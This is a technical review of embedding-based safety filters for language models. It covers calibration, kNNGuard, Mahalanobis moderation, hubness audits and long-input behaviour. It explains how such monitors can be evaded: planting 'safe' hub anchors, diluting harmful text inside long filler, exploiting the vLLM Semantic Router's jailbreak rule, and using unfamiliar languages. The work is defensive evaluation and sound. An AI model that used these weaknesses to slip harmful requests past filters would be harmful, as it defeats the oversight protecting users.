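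Bista and colleagues tested their method with a target false-positive rate of 1%. With scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 4, a threshold tuned in the usual way on validation data gave a rate of 4.0%. Their method gave 0.8% but reduced recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. With a fine-tuned BERT classifier, the two methods hardly differed, at 0.8% and 0.6%. BERT produced 1,176 different scores and Claude only 11, so with Claude many inputs tied with others, and no threshold could separate tied inputs.

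Neighbour votes often produce tied scores, which are rare with plain cosines. An unweighted vote among 13 neighbours has only 14 possible results. Weighting the votes by distance, as kNNGuard does, allows many more, but an input whose neighbours all carry the "rejected" label still scores exactly 1. If more than 1% of harmless inputs score 1, the filter can keep its false-positive rate within 1% only by flagging nothing.

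The harmless sample must resemble the traffic the filter will process. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, about twice the target. A sample of real traffic avoids much of this problem, but it may contain a few harmful requests. Reviewers can find the ones that would affect the threshold by reading down from the highest score until they have confirmed enough harmless requests to set it.

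### From scores to probabilities

A cosine of 0.72 tells an operator little, so developers sometimes convert scores into estimated probabilities of harm. A common choice is the sigmoid curve

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

where s is the score, and a and b are constants fitted to labelled requests. Tacheny used this curve and two more flexible ones to convert cosines into human similarity ratings. With plain cosines, as few as 29.0% of the pairs that an encoder scored at 0.8 or higher also had human ratings that high. After the conversion, the share was between 78.9% and 85.9% for every encoder and curve, so the same threshold meant nearly the same thing for all six encoders.

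The choice of curve matters near the top of the scale. None of the test pairs reached 0.9 with the sigmoid, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted none of them. Isotonic regression, the most flexible method, fits a step function that never decreases. It can reach 1, but it needs more labelled data and maps all scores on the same step to the same value.

Converting scores with an increasing curve never reverses their order, so it can't make a filter better at separating harmful from harmless requests. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that a similar correction made the stated confidence of language-model moderators 2.8 to 6.0 times more accurate but left their false alarms and misses unchanged. A converted score is easier to interpret and to combine with other evidence, but a filter that only needs to block or pass requests can skip the conversion.

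Probabilities fitted on a balanced dataset are far too high for ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose the curve gives a request a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 0.1% of real traffic is harmful, the odds become 9 × 0.001/0.999, or about 0.009, and the probability drops to about 0.9%. This correction assumes that harmful and harmless requests otherwise resemble those in the training data.

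### Uncertainty and recalibration

Error rates from small tests are uncertain. If a filter catches 90 of 100 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 82% to 95%. If it flags 20 of 1,000 harmless ones, the interval for its false-positive rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, precision is 2.6% at the worse ends of both intervals and 7.2% at the better ends.

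These intervals apply to a threshold the developer chose beforehand. A developer who tries 50 thresholds and reports only the best result will probably overstate the classifier's performance. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which controls errors in image classification, fixes the list of candidate rules before using the calibration labels and computes error bounds that hold for the whole list at once. If no candidate meets the requirement, it certifies none. Developers of safety filters should also accept that no candidate may qualify. In tests by Bista and colleagues, GPT-4o met the 1% target with a recall of only 56.4%, and they concluded they would reject it for this use.

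Changing the encoder, the prefix, the pooling method or the anchors requires a new threshold, set on a fresh sample of harmless inputs. When a deny-list scores each input by its similarity to the closest anchor, adding an anchor can raise an input's score but never lower it. If the threshold stays the same, the false-positive rate therefore either stays the same or rises.

Changes in traffic are harder to notice. When harm is rare, the share of all requests that the filter flags is almost equal to its false-positive rate. In the example with 0.1% harmful traffic, the filter flags 2.09% of requests and its false-positive rate is 2%. A developer can monitor the flagged share without labels and investigate if it changes, although a steady share doesn't prove that recall has stayed the same.

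### How kNNGuard combines its votes

Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, apply nearest-neighbour voting to the internal states of a language model. They use the model as it is, without further training. Each task has its own bank of 100 prompts, half allowed and half rejected. Ronchetti gives the formulas and settings for each step:

1. The program puts an instruction before each prompt that asks the language model to classify it. It then records the model's hidden state at the last token in nine evenly spaced layers.
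2. In each layer, it standardizes the state with the bank's averages and standard deviations, then scales the result to length 1.
3. It calculates how well each layer separates the two classes and gives better layers more weight.
4. For a new input, it holds the distance-weighted vote of the 13 nearest bank examples in each layer and averages the nine results using the layer weights.
5. It holds a separate vote with embeddings of the same 100 prompts from all-MiniLM-L6-v2.
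6. The program combines the two scores, giving preference to the one further from 0.5.

The average in step 2 is taken over equal numbers of prompts from both classes, so subtracting it doesn't remove the difference between them. But the subtraction ties the filter to other properties of the bank, such as its typical prompt length, and Ronchetti found that performance drops on much longer inputs.

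In step 3, the program computes a separation score J for each layer. It divides the squared distance between the two class averages by the sum of the two classes' spreads. A class's spread is the mean squared distance of its examples from their average. The layer's weight is e^J divided by the sum of e^J over all nine layers. After standardization, J equals 2ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between the classes. A layer with a share of 20% (J = 0.50) gets only 1.3 times the weight of a layer with a share of 10% (J = 0.22). The weighting therefore changes little unless some layers separate the classes much better than others. SALLIE, a related detector by Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), averages the scores of neighbouring layers.

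Step 6 measures confidence as the distance from 0.5. Suppose the language model's score is 0.90 and the sentence encoder's is 0.30. The confidences are 0.40 and 0.20, and because they differ by more than 0.1, the program keeps only the 0.90. With scores of 0.70 and 0.35, the confidences are 0.20 and 0.15, which differ by only 0.05, so the program averages the scores, weighted by confidence, and gets 0.55. This confidence measures only agreement among neighbours, so even an input unlike anything in the bank can get a confident score.

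The security company Mindgard developed kNNGuard with Lancaster University. Mindgard's own summary, *kNNGuard* (2026), compares the system with two trained guard models. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.

| Filter | Average F1 | False-positive rate plus miss rate | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 87.4% | 26.3% | 47 ms |
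| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 35.9% | 455 ms |

Mindgard tested kNNGuard in six domains but the guard models only in the domains relevant to them, so the averages aren't fully comparable. Building the 100-prompt bank took 7.95 seconds, and building one from 13,854 prompts took about 7 minutes. Fine-tuning the same language model on the larger set took about 7 hours.

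kNNGuard's accuracy figures depend heavily on the topical domains. Its F1 was 99.1% on coding instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts. If the overall average weights the six domains equally, F1 must average about 76.9% on the other three, which are general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes). That is slightly below the Safety Guard's 79.2%, although the two averages may not cover the same domains. Ronchetti's independent test on short prompts from a general safety dataset gave an AUROC of 0.810 with one language model and 0.746 with another. The speed advantage is therefore clearer than any advantage in detecting harm.

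F1 also depends on how common harm is, because precision does. The filter in the base-rate example would have an F1 of 93.8% on a balanced test set and 8.2% on traffic that is 0.1% harmful.

### What Mahalanobis distance corrects

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, also use a language model's last-token states but replace the neighbours' vote with distances to two averages, one for safe prompts and one for harmful ones. Their method, the Latent Prototype Moderator, now has the name MLPM. It measures Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the data normally vary:

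d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the input's vector, μ is a class average and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides the difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation, then computes the ordinary distance.

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. The safe inputs average (0, 0), the harmful inputs average (4, 4), and a new input is at (9, 0.5).

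| Distance from the input | To the safe average | To the harmful average | Nearer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | 9.0 | 6.1 | Harmful |
| Mahalanobis | 1.0 | 3.5 | Safe |

Straight-line distance depends mostly on the first coordinate, where a difference of 9 is common. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to the second, where the input is much closer to the safe average than to the harmful one. Standardizing each coordinate would have the same effect here. But Mahalanobis distance also corrects for correlations, so two coordinates that nearly always rise and fall together don't count as independent evidence. It can therefore handle a dominant direction that runs diagonally across many coordinates, which standardizing can't.

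Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared the two distances on eight datasets with four language models. Mahalanobis distance raised the average F1 by 5.8 to 10.4 points when they used only the last layer, and by 4.4 to 7.2 points when they combined several layers. They didn't compare it with cosine, so the gain over a cosine filter could be smaller, especially if the filter already standardizes its vectors. Among versions built on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best averaged 90.2%, against 88.9% for WildGuard, the strongest guard model they tested. The best version wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts, which would still mean around 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 ordinary requests.

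The correction requires more data than a simple average. For hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Mahalanobis distance equals straight-line distance after whitening, so it carries the same risk as whitening when there are too few examples. Chrabąszcz and colleagues limit this risk by using one matrix for both classes and an adjustment that stabilizes the estimate. They report competitive results with as few as 1,000 labelled prompts.

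When the two classes share a matrix, the boundary where the two distances are equal is flat, so choosing the class with the nearer average is the same as using a linear classifier. The classifier's direction is the difference between the two averages, adjusted for the normal variation in the data. Kadadekar's repair of the centroid filter used the unadjusted difference. The probability formula printed in the MLPM paper favours the more distant class, so anyone implementing the method from the paper should check the sign.

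### Centroids and classifiers at a topic gate

Rzepka and colleagues compared a centroid filter with a linear classifier for their export-control chatbot. Both had to refuse off-topic queries that contained one to five export-control terms added by the researchers. The added terms test the assumption that a text close to the permitted topic is a question about it. The table shows the refusal rates on the larger test set of 336 queries.

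| Encoder | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | Classifier, 1 term | Classifier, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98.5% | 100% | 98.2% | 51.5% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71.4% | 58.3% | 96.4% | 64.3% |
| bge-m3 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 97.0% | 70.2% |
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 78.0% | 19.6% | 89.3% | 56.5% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55.1% | 8.9% | 98.2% | 68.5% |

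Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid filter is significantly more robust to added terms than the classifier, but their full results support this only for bge-multilingual-gemma2. The results cover two test sets, five encoders and five different numbers of added terms, and the classifier refused more queries in 38 of the 50 comparisons. Of the 12 in which the centroid filter refused more, ten used bge-multilingual-gemma2 and two used bert-base-japanese. With five added terms, the centroid filter refused an average of 43.1% of queries across the encoders in the table, and the classifier refused 62.2%.

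They suggest that added terms dilute a query and push it away from the tight cluster of genuine questions, which would explain why refusals with bge-multilingual-gemma2 rose slightly with the number of terms. But the same effect could make the filter refuse a genuine question that lists several technical terms. They report no refusal rate for on-topic queries, and a filter that refused everything would also score 100%. They also tuned the centroid's threshold on the questions used to build the filters, so they have no independent check on how many legitimate users it would turn away.

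Rzepka and colleagues also translated 34 off-topic queries into English and tested them on filters built only from Japanese examples. The classifier refused at least 33 of the 34 with every encoder. The centroid filter refused all of them with three encoders, but only 28 with bge-m3 and 27 with sentence-bert-base-ja-en. One of those three encoders was bert-base-japanese, a purely Japanese model that may place any English text far from the Japanese questions. A filter may therefore refuse English off-topic queries because of their language rather than their topic, so a bilingual service would also need to test on-topic questions in English. The same weakness would be more dangerous in a deny-list, because harmful requests in an unfamiliar language could land far from every anchor and pass.

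Rzepka and colleagues propose training the classifier on queries with added terms, a sensible but untested remedy. In their results and Kadadekar's, a trained linear classifier did better than a plain centroid in most cases. Calibration already requires labelled requests, so a developer can collect some more, train a classifier on those and compare its recall with the cosine rule's at the same false-positive rate. A cosine rule may still be better when labelled harmful examples are very scarce, or when the operator needs to change the policy within minutes by editing the anchors.

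## Building a reference bank without dominant examples

The anchors in a reference bank rarely influence decisions equally. A few, called hubs, may influence most decisions, while others influence none. Hubness is the tendency of an embedding space to contain hubs, and a developer can measure it by counting how many decisions each anchor influences.

### Counting how often each anchor appears

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, define the k-occurrence count N_k(x) as the number of times a point x appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points in a dataset. *NeighborRetr* (2025), a study of search across text and video, counts appearances over a set of queries instead. Counting over queries suits a filter better because the filter's inputs and anchors are different texts.

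Suppose a developer runs 10,000 queries against a bank of 1,000 anchors with k = 10. Each query returns a list of its ten nearest anchors, so the lists have 100,000 places in total, an average of 100 per anchor. If every anchor had the same chance of filling a place, about 95% of anchors would fill between 80 and 120. An anchor that fills 5,000 places is among the ten nearest for half of all queries, so it is clearly a hub. Anchors that fill few places or none are called antihubs. Because the total number of places is fixed, every hub leaves fewer for the other anchors.

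Small banks limit how dominant an anchor can be. kNNGuard uses 13 of its 100 anchors for each input, so the average anchor is used for 13% of inputs. Even an anchor used for every input would be used only 7.7 times as often as the average. In the bank of 1,000, an anchor could be used 100 times as often as the average.

To summarize all the counts in one number, Radovanović and colleagues use their skewness:

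S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

E is the average over all points, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. The skewness is 0 when the counts are symmetric around the mean and large when a few counts are far above the rest.

### Why some anchors dominate

Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of another, using straight-line distance. The skewness of these counts was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.21 in 100. In the higher dimensions, the points closest to the mean of the data became hubs, meaning they were near neighbours of unusually many other points. Points near the mean are closer to the other points on average in any number of dimensions, but the researchers proved that this advantage grows with the number of dimensions once that number is large enough.

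If all embeddings have length 1 and m is the average of the input embeddings, the average cosine similarity between an anchor a and the inputs is a · m. An anchor that points in nearly the same direction as m therefore gets higher scores from inputs of every kind.

Suppose most of the 1,000 anchors have an average cosine of 0.20 with the inputs, and each anchor's cosines follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.051, the value for random directions in 384 dimensions. An anchor then needs a cosine of about 0.319 to be among the ten nearest to an input. A typical anchor reaches this for 1% of inputs, or 100 of 10,000. An anchor with an average of 0.30 reaches it for about 3,600, and one with an average of 0.10 almost never does. In three dimensions the standard deviation would be 0.58, so raising an anchor's average by 0.10 would have little effect on how often it was among the ten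 nearest.

The shared direction that causes anisotropy can create hubs, but only if some anchors contain more of it than others. Hubs can also form around local centres. In most of the 50 real datasets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, how often a point appeared among other points' nearest neighbours depended more on its distance from its own cluster's centre than from the overall mean.

Shortening the vectors does not easily reduce skewness. Across the 50 datasets, skewness correlated with the number of coordinates (0.62) and more strongly with the intrinsic dimension (0.80), which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to preserve the distances between points. When the researchers removed coordinates by principal component analysis, skewness stayed about the same until only a small share remained. Removing more beyond that point can discard useful information.

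### Effects on votes and thresholds

A harmful anchor that is a hub causes false alarms because it appears among the neighbours of many harmless inputs. A safe anchor that is a hub adds safe votes to harmful requests, so the filter lets some of them through. If the anchors for a type of harm never appear among any input's neighbours, the bank may seem to cover that harm even though the filter can't detect it.

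With 13 neighbours of equal weight, one hub changes the score by at most 1/13, or about 0.08. It can therefore change only close decisions, although several hubs with the same label can have a much larger effect. With k = 1, a hub determines every decision in which it is the nearest anchor.

Rare types of harm are especially likely to be outvoted. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) argues that documents on minority topics become antihubs because documents on popular topics fill the space around them. Even without crowding, a rare harm with three anchors can receive at most three of 13 votes, and the rest come from anchors on other subjects.

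Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness does not occur when a fixed distance limit, rather than a ranking, determines which points count as neighbours. The number of neighbours is then not capped, so one anchor can't displace another. If a deny-list blocks every request above a fixed similarity threshold, a harmful anchor blocks the same requests no matter what else the bank contains.

But an anchor near the average input still scores higher than the others. In the invented example, with a threshold of 0.40, the anchor that averages 0.30 would match about 250 of 10,000 inputs, while a typical anchor would match fewer than one. A single anchor can therefore still cause many of a threshold filter's false alarms, even though it can't prevent other anchors from matching.

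The jailbreak rule in vLLM Semantic Router has a fixed threshold, but a harmless anchor that is similar to nearly every request (a hub) can still weaken it. The rule subtracts a request's highest similarity to a harmless anchor from its similarity to the harmful anchors. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.62 against the harmful anchors and 0.45 against the harmless ones. The difference of 0.17 is above the default threshold of 0.10, so the rule flags the request. If the operator adds a harmless anchor that scores 0.55 against nearly everything, the difference falls to 0.07 and the request passes.

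### Hubness in sentence encoders

*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) measures hubness in four widely available sentence encoders. It also uses nearest-neighbour votes to classify texts by topic, before and after correcting for hubness. The table shows the results on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups.

| Encoder | Skewness before | Skewness after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
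|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 11.53 | 1.98 | 29.5% | 27.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 11.45 | 1.88 | 32.4% | 30.0% |
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 7.58 | 1.89 | 31.8% | 28.9% |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 6.61 | 2.05 | 32.2% | 29.6% |

The correction first replaces the values of each coordinate with values from a standard normal distribution, keeping their order, and scales every vector to length 1. It then replaces the distance between two texts with an estimated probability that they are each other's nearest neighbours. This removed 7% to 9% of the errors, a modest gain for such a large drop in skewness. Some of the gain may not come from reduced hubness, because the first step also weakens coordinates that dominate the similarity score.

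On two other collections, the same encoders had an initial skewness of only about 2, and the correction hardly changed the error rate. Hubness therefore depends on the texts as well as the encoder, and a developer should measure it on the filter's own inputs before trying to reduce it.

Some of the largest hubs were blank texts. The collection contained 268 of them, and in the example that Nielsen and Hansen examined, ten were each among the nearest neighbours of more than 100 texts, while 252 were not among the nearest neighbours of any text. Blank texts have identical vectors and so tie for every input, which means the search may have returned the same ten each time. Part of the apparent problem with the encoder may therefore come from blank or duplicate entries, which are easy to delete.

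More recent work focuses on search across different media. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that its correction lowers skewness more than an earlier method on several datasets. These measurements all come from topic classification or retrieval, so they don't show how many errors hubs cause in a safety filter.

### Centring and local correction

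Centring can also reduce hubness. For an embedding x and the average input m, with the result scaled back to length 1, the formula is

x′ = (x − m) / ‖x − m‖

The centred inputs average to zero before the final scaling, so every anchor's average dot product with them is zero. The scaling changes these averages only slightly if the centred vectors have similar lengths. In simulations by Radovanović and colleagues, cosine produced no hubs when the data followed a normal distribution centred on zero. But real texts form clusters, and centring on one overall average does not remove hubs near the centre of a cluster.

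Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), a method first used for translating words, corrects each region separately. For an input x and an anchor a, the score is

CSLS(x, a) = 2 cos(x, a) − r(x) − r(a)

where r(a) is the average cosine between the anchor and its nearest inputs in a sample, and r(x) is the average cosine between the input and its nearest anchors. An anchor that is close to many inputs has a high r(a) and loses more. Suppose r(x) is 0.40. A hub with a cosine of 0.50 and an r(a) of 0.48 gets 1.00 − 0.40 − 0.48 = 0.12. A more specific anchor with a cosine of 0.45 and an r(a) of 0.30 gets 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.20, so it now ranks above the hub.

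In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte (2026) applied CSLS to a score for how closely an image matches an artist's style, taking the neighbours for both terms from a single collection of artworks. For 12 of 89 artists, another artist's works typically scored higher than the artist's own. CSLS reduced this to 4, although results were slightly worse for 23 artists. In a test of whether two works were by the same artist, CSLS raised the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.905. When the two artists had similar styles, the AUROC rose from 0.709 to 0.737.

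A deny-list needs a modified version of CSLS. A typical harmful request may be close to many harmful anchors, which gives it a high r(x), so the full formula would lower the scores of the requests that the filter most needs to catch. A developer could leave out r(x) and compute r(a) from harmless traffic only. The rule 2 cos(x, a) − r(a) ≥ θ is then the same as

cos(x, a) ≥ (θ + r(a)) / 2

which gives each anchor its own threshold, with higher thresholds for anchors that are close to harmless requests. This is a reasonable idea to test, but Frochte's results don't show that it works for safety filters. Frochte also warns that corrected scores from different reference collections are not comparable. A developer who changes the sample or the anchors should therefore recompute the corrections before resetting the threshold.

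### Auditing the bank

Reading the anchors is not enough to find the hubs. One might expect general texts to be close to everything, but Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, found otherwise in a collection of 100,000 documents on finance and biomedicine. Definitions and overviews were no more hub-like than random documents, with an AUROC of 0.518 for telling the two groups apart. An audit has to count appearances:

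1. Delete blank and duplicate anchors.
2. Collect several thousand confirmed harmless inputs and as many labelled harmful ones as possible, leaving out any that served as anchors.
3. Count each anchor's appearances separately for the two groups, with the filter's own value of k. For a threshold filter, count how often each anchor exceeds the threshold.
4. Review the anchors with the highest counts and those with a count of zero.
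5. Rewrite or remove the faulty anchors, repeat the count, set a new threshold and measure recall again.

An anchor with a high count is not necessarily faulty, because its subject may be common in the traffic. Radovanović and colleagues therefore count "bad" occurrences, in which the neighbour and the input have different labels. For a harmful anchor, these are its appearances among the neighbours of harmless inputs. Across their 50 datasets, the share of bad occurrences tended to be higher where clusters contained points with different labels (correlation 0.85). Harmful and harmless questions about one subject, such as phishing, are likely to form such mixed clusters.

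A developer can reduce a bad hub's weight in the vote instead of deleting it. Radovanović and colleagues multiply each vote by e^(−h), where h is the number of standard deviations by which the anchor's bad occurrences exceed the average. An anchor two standard deviations above the average keeps 14% of its normal weight. This weighting improved nearest-neighbour classification on the six datasets they show.

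Deleting the same points from the training data can harm a classifier. Removing the points with the most bad occurrences reduced the accuracy of support vector machines more than removing random points did, because such points often show where the boundary between the classes lies. A team that also trains a classifier on its anchors should keep these points in the training data.

Zero counts are informative only with enough queries. *HypRAG* (2026) reports that, with one way of pooling, 97.45% of 100,000 passages never appeared in the top ten for any of 6,980 queries. Those queries filled only 69,800 places, so at least 30.2% of the passages had to be missing even without hubness. The figure also comes from an unusual encoder that doesn't compare texts by cosine. With 10,000 queries and 1,000 anchors, there are enough places, but an anchor may still have a zero count because no query covered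 its subject. The tester can check this by writing several paraphrases of the anchor and seeing whether it appears among their neighbours. If it doesn't, the bank has a gap, because either other anchors are crowding it out or the encoder doesn't place the paraphrases near it.

The audit should also add up the counts by topic. In Frochte's collection, Francisco Goya's works were the closest competitors for seven of the 89 artists, although they didn't appear unusually often among the nearest neighbours of individual images. Goya's works were very similar to one another, which raised their typical similarity to other artists' works. A tight group of anchors could similarly distort a filter that compares averages, even if none of them is a hub.

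### Hubs that outsiders plant

Someone who can add items to a collection may create a hub on purpose. This threat applies to a safety filter only if outsiders can add to its bank, for example when the system automatically turns user reports or blocked prompts into anchors. If the operator writes and reviews every anchor, an attacker would first have to break into the system that stores them.

The evidence comes from retrieval. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, added one altered image to a collection of 5,000 searched with written descriptions. It ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 queries, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. When the queries were also images, with the same encoder, a planted image ranked first for only 5.5% of them but was among the top ten for 87.7%. That collection held 200 images, which makes the top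 ten easier to reach. Still, a vote among 13 neighbours could be more exposed to a planted example than a rule that uses only the nearest anchor.

A standard correction for natural hubs lowers the scores of items that are close to many typical queries. It reduced the share of queries for which a planted hub targeting all queries ranked first from 85.1% to zero. For planted hubs targeting a single topic, the share fell only from 100% to 95.3%, because few of the typical queries concerned that topic. In a safety filter, a similar planted example labelled "safe" might let through harmful requests on one subject while the filter worked normally on all others.

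Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe an open-source scanner that looks for planted hubs with four tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Frequency | How far an item's count of appearances lies above the median |
| Spread | Whether its appearances are spread over many unrelated topics |
| Stability | Whether it keeps appearing after small random changes to the queries |
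| Duplication | Whether the collection contains copies or near-copies of it |

The frequency test uses the median because a large hub distorts the mean and the standard deviation. For example, with counts of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 5,000, the largest is only 2 standard deviations above the mean. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826, the usual factor for making it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 7.4, so the largest count is about 660 of these units above the median.

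Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. Reviewing the ten most suspicious items, an alert budget of 0.2%, found nine of the ten hubs. Reviewing 20 items found all ten, so half of the alerts were false. The 0.2% budget doesn't work for a small bank, since 0.2% of 100 anchors is less than one anchor, but the operator can review every anchor by hand.

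The scanner was worse at finding hubs aimed at one topic. In a test with 10 planted hubs of this kind and 15 harmless general hubs, the harmless ones filled the alert budget, and the scanner found none of the planted ones. It found all 10 when Habler and colleagues restricted the queries to the targeted topic. They did not test attackers who know how the scanner works and adapt to it.

A periodic scan leaves a new item active until the next check, so Pathak and Sharma test each item before it enters the collection. They calculate the share of stored sample queries for which the item would be among the nearest neighbours, and hold it back for review if the share is too high. The check caught every planted hub in their main test and held back about 1% of ordinary documents. When attacks had to be actual text, it caught an average of 91% over five runs.

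It also held back 86% of the natural hubs, because the count doesn't distinguish accidental hubs from planted ones. This is a serious problem for a search engine, which would lose legitimate documents. It matters less for a reference bank, where an anchor that dominates by accident also deserves review.

Unlike Habler and colleagues, Pathak and Sharma found no benefit from checking each topic separately with any of five text encoders. In their data, a hub that appeared often for one topic also appeared often overall. They expect topic checks to help only when a subject is isolated from the rest of the collection, but in one small, specialized subject a planted hub could evade both topic and overall checks. A bank for a narrow field such as export controls could have the same weakness. An operator who accepts anchors from outside should therefore record who supplied each one and have a person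 approve it before the filter uses it.

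## Handling long and short texts

A developer may tune a filter on one-sentence prompts and later run it on pasted contracts, email threads or whole reports. The same harmful sentence can score very differently in these longer texts, because length affects a cosine filter in four ways.

| Effect | What happens | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The encoder discards everything after a fixed number of tokens | Encoders with a low limit, such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
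| Dilution | A relevant passage makes up only a small part of the text's single vector | Any filter that uses one vector per text |
| Drift | A language model's hidden states move to a different region as the input grows | Filters that compare hidden states |
| Crowding | Embeddings of long texts lie closer together, whatever their subject | Some encoders much more than others |

Truncation and dilution lower the score of a harmful passage in a long text, so a deny-list may miss it. Crowding raises the scores of texts unrelated to the anchors, which causes false alarms. Drift can cause both misses and false alarms.

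### Dilution by pooling

Suppose a document has ten passages of equal length, each with an embedding of length 1. One passage matches an anchor exactly. The other nine are unrelated to it and to each other, so all ten vectors stand at right angles. Mean pooling produces their average, μ. Its dot product with the anchor is 1/10 and its length is 1/√10, so

cos(μ, anchor) = (1/10) / (1/√10) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32

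The matching passage would score 1 on its own. In a document with k passages, the cosine is 1/√k, which is below 0.5 when k is greater than 4.

Most encoders give unrelated passages a positive cosine similarity, which changes the results. The next table repeats the calculation with a background cosine r of 0.5 between all unrelated passages.

| Comparison | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching passage alone, with the anchor | 1.00 | 1.00 |
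| Unrelated passage alone, with the anchor | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Ten passages, one of them matching, with the anchor | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Ten unrelated passages, with the anchor | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Two unrelated ten-passage documents, with each other | 0.00 | 0.91 |

When r is 0.5, the gap between a match and a mismatch shrinks from 0.50 for single passages to 0.07 for documents. The last row shows crowding, where long documents look alike because averaging cancels much of what is specific to each passage and keeps what they all share.

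Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove that under simple averaging, the mean cosine between a text of k passages and those passages is √(1 − C(k − 1)/k), where C is the mean cosine distance between the passages. More varied texts are therefore further from their parts on average. The same pattern appears in real encoders, which process the passages together instead of averaging finished vectors. When the researchers joined ten sentences and encoded the result once, the variety of the sentences predicted their distance from the joint vector, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 across five encoders and five collections of text.

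Dilution also affects trained guard models, even though they don't compare pooled vectors with anchors. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful texts inside neutral Wikipedia passages, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guard-model configurations, recall fell by 50 percentage points on average between the shortest and longest inputs. As a control, they filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful text. In the paired comparison, recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with neutral filler, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% with copies. Most of the loss therefore came from the harmful text's shrinking share of the input. The 18-point drop in the control only roughly estimates the effect of length alone, because a text repeated hundreds of times is an unusual input.

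### The kNNGuard audit

Ronchetti measured how input length affects kNNGuard, a filter that combines votes on a language model's hidden states with votes on sentence embeddings. The audit used two language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, and a reference bank of prompts of at most 256 tokens. On harm moderation, the hidden-state branch had an average AUROC of 0.742 for inputs of up to 256 tokens, 0.682 for inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens and 0.554 for longer ones, which is barely better than guessing.

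Ronchetti attributes much of this to drift. If long inputs share an offset that the bank of short examples lacks, standardizing with the bank's averages doesn't remove it, and the offset can make up much of the resulting vector. On a second task, detecting answers that a source passage doesn't support, Ronchetti compared the average vector of the bank's allowed examples with that of new allowed inputs. With Qwen, their cosine similarity was 0.840 for short inputs, 0.179 for medium ones and 0.255 for long ones. With Gemma, it was 0.910, 0.063 and 0.248.

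In these figures, the longer inputs lie far from the bank, but length may not be the only reason. The cosine rises again between medium and long inputs, whereas it would keep falling if inputs drifted steadily away from the bank as they got longer. The short bank also came from only one of the six collections in the test data, so some of the distance may be due to differences in subject or style.

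Ronchetti then tried several remedies, none of which required training. The table shows the average AUROC on harm moderation for inputs above 1,000 tokens.

| Set-up | Hidden states | Sentence embeddings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original short bank | 0.554 | 0.785 | 0.721 |
| One bank, half short and half long examples | 0.672 | 0.895 | 0.876 |
| Separate bank for longer inputs | 0.722 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
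| Separate bank and an encoder without truncation | 0.722 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| The same, with scoring by windows | 0.828 | 0.853 | 0.853 |

With separate banks, the program counts an input's tokens and uses the bank for that length. Each bank has its own averages, standard deviations and layer weights. Results on short inputs stay exactly the same. The mixed bank lowered the combined AUROC on short inputs from 0.810 to 0.791 with Qwen and from 0.746 to 0.700 with Gemma, because it used one set of averages for two groups of vectors.

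For window scoring, the program takes the hidden state at every 256th token, scores each one against the bank and averages the two highest scores. This needs no extra run of the language model. Each state reflects all the text up to its position, so each window contains the earlier ones instead of covering a separate piece. Taking only the highest score lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.828 to 0.815.

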